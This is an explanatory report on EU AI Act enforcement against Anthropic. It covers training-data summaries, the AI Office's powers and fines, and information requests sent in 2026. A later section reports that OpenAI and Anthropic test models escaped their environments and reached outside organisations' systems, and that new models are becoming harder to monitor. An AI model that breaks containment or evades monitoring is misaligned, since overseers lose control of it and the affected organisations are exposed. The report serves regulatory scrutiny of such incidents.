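Anthropic posts its summaries on a dedicated page, which the Lab's researchers say they found only by accident after a lot of manual searching. They had similar trouble with Google and Mistral. The Commission's notice requires providers to publish each summary on their official website "in a clearly visible and accessible manner", and alongside the model wherever they distribute it publicly.

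The hub's training-data paragraph for Opus 5 does not mention the summary, and neither do the paragraphs for the five models released after it. The Opus 5 summary refers readers to Anthropic's system cards but not to the hub. Someone who starts at the hub could therefore read everything Anthropic says there about Opus 5's training data without learning that a longer account exists. A link in each model's report would fix this and take almost no work to add.

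### Do the summaries help rightsholders?

The Commission says in its FAQ that the summaries will help rightsholders judge what kinds of content a provider used and whether it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. Blankvoort and colleagues call the duty to publish them the best available chance to see what goes into leading models, despite the template's serious shortcomings.

The summary for Opus 5 has little practical benefit. A website owner can learn from it which crawler to block in future, but not whether Anthropic has already used the site. An author can learn that Anthropic trained on physical texts, but not which ones. The Lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. Nothing in the summary would help confirm or refute such a claim.

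A complete list of domains would help large sites most, because the template ranks domains by the amount of content scraped, and a small blog or local newspaper would often fall outside the top 10%. For these smaller sites, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. This is voluntary. Anthropic doesn't mention such a service in the Opus 5 summary, and the only contact detail it gives there is a postal address in Dublin.

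Some critics blame the template itself. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed a stricter version with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the template's broad scope but argues that the Commission weakened the requirements for detail. The think tank's later *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complains that major providers were releasing models without meeting even this lower standard.

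Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what is in a dataset does not create accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind it stay hidden. This matters less to a publisher who only wants to know whether a company copied its site, since a domain list could show this for the largest sources. But someone who wants to challenge how Anthropic chose or filtered its data would learn little about those decisions even from a fully completed template.

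## How the AI Office checks compliance

The AI Office depended on providers' cooperation until it gained its full powers on 2 August 2026. In June, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that providers would have to comply with requests for information and access to models once the Office had those powers, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

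### Four powers, from questions to fines

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out these powers. The AI Office carries out most of the enforcement work, but the Commission formally decides on orders and fines.

| Step | What the EU can do | What signing the Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand the technical documentation and anything else needed to check compliance | A signatory can expect fewer requests but must still answer them |
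| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access up to and including source code | A signatory can expect fewer evaluations but cannot refuse one |
| Orders | Require the provider to comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No exemption, though the Code gives both sides a written standard to argue from |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount |

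The entries on fewer requests and evaluations come from the Commission's guidelines for providers, where the Commission warns that companies that haven't signed the Code may face more of both because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A signatory such as Anthropic already sends the Office a Safety and Security Model Report for its most capable models, which the Office can check before requesting any information.

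The AI Office does not have to go through all four steps. It can evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The second kind of evaluation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

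The 3% limit applies to Anthropic, because 3% of turnover is more than €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can also be fined for refusing a request for information, even if it has met all its documentation duties. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers carry the same maximum fine.

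### The first requests, 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published by the privacy association IAPP. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, so this account is probably the closest to the letters themselves. Some outlets give 29 August, which cannot be right. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already described requests sent that week, and Borak (2026) reported them the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

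Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

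Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Borak, a Commission spokesman gave MLex the same figure for requests about safety, security and training sent to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission contacted 30-odd companies in total and only the most advanced developers had to answer the safety questions. Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

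The Commission did not name the recipients in August, and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one. In October, Virkkunen said in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Anthropic was therefore probably among the August recipients, although Virkkunen may have been referring to a later request.

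The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading given the amount of information requested. The wording probably comes from EU competition law, where a "simple" request is the first stage and a binding decision can follow. That would fit Euractiv's description, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and can then fine the company for not replying.

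According to Mätzler, the AI Office was very cooperative until August. It now expects companies to have worked out whether their models are general-purpose models and whether they carry systemic risk. Companies should also have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative if they need one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. Businesses that build on Claude can use the reporting channel if Anthropic tells them too little about a model.

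### The inquiry into training-data summaries

The copyright questions are also the first official check on the public training-data summaries. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered its earlier, informal questions about copyright.

Anthropic could belong to the first group, because six Claude models have no known summary. There is no public evidence that the Commission has asked about them. Other companies have larger gaps. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab counted 20 models from all providers that seemed to lack a summary, and MiniMax was the only Chinese provider it found that had published any. This may be one reason Chinese companies received requests.

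Virkkunen described the inquiry as being about missing summaries and unanswered questions, not poor answers. It may therefore not yet cover the omissions in the Opus 5 summary, such as the list of crawled domains. The AI Office has probably heard about these omissions, since the AI Accountability Lab says it is sharing its findings with the Office.

### Requests about models that escaped their tests

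In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and gained access to outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. The companies had already volunteered documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient.

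This is the only known case in which the AI Office has assessed material that Anthropic chose to provide. Neither side has named the documents, so the judgement may not concern the hub. But it suggests that the Office will not accept a company's own selection of information when it wants to know something specific.

It is less clear when the questions about the incidents began. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, the same subjects as in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that a few days earlier she had told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The August letters may therefore have touched on the problem already.

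The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Act scientific panel has contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November.

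The request for every instance goes well beyond the incidents in the news. Panel members had told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. If Anthropic has had escapes that it has not made public, and the Act applies to them, the company must now disclose them to the regulator or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes during testing?

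Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market, so several lawyers doubt that the Commission has any power to act on the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks the drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. If that is right, the EU would have to amend the Act before it could penalise such an incident.

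Virkkunen disagrees and considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official explained the reasoning to Euronews, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase but can do so if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

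By that test, the case against OpenAI is easier to make than the case against Anthropic. OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face, a worldwide platform for sharing AI models, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Anthropic's model got into three organisations, but no comparable effect is publicly known, and the AI Office was still asking about this in the autumn.

The official's argument has some support in the Act. Under Article 2(8), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the drafters did not mean to exempt every test. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

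The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that sources told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty to reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Lawyers for the companies could answer that the duty begins only when the particular model reaches the market, and that risks from development matter from then on. If they are right, much depends on which model escaped and whether Anthropic later released it in the EU.

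By signing the Code, Anthropic agreed to assess systemic risks continuously, which would make it awkward to argue that its testing is outside the AI Office's remit. But the Commission can fine Anthropic only for breaching the Act, so breaking a commitment in the Code would not be enough by itself.

### No decision by early December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no decision, order or fine against Anthropic under the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent the companies requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received".

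Anthropic has therefore answered, but its reply is not public. It disclosed the incidents in the summer but has made no known public statement about the requests or whether it thinks the Act applies. According to Stanciuc, neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

The AI Office is still working out how to carry out the next step, an evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations. In these, independent evaluators have access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, similar to the access an employee has. The AI Office is asking who would be qualified to do this, whether they should see incident records and also models that only the company's staff can use, and how much of their reports a provider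 could redact.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, summarised by Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.
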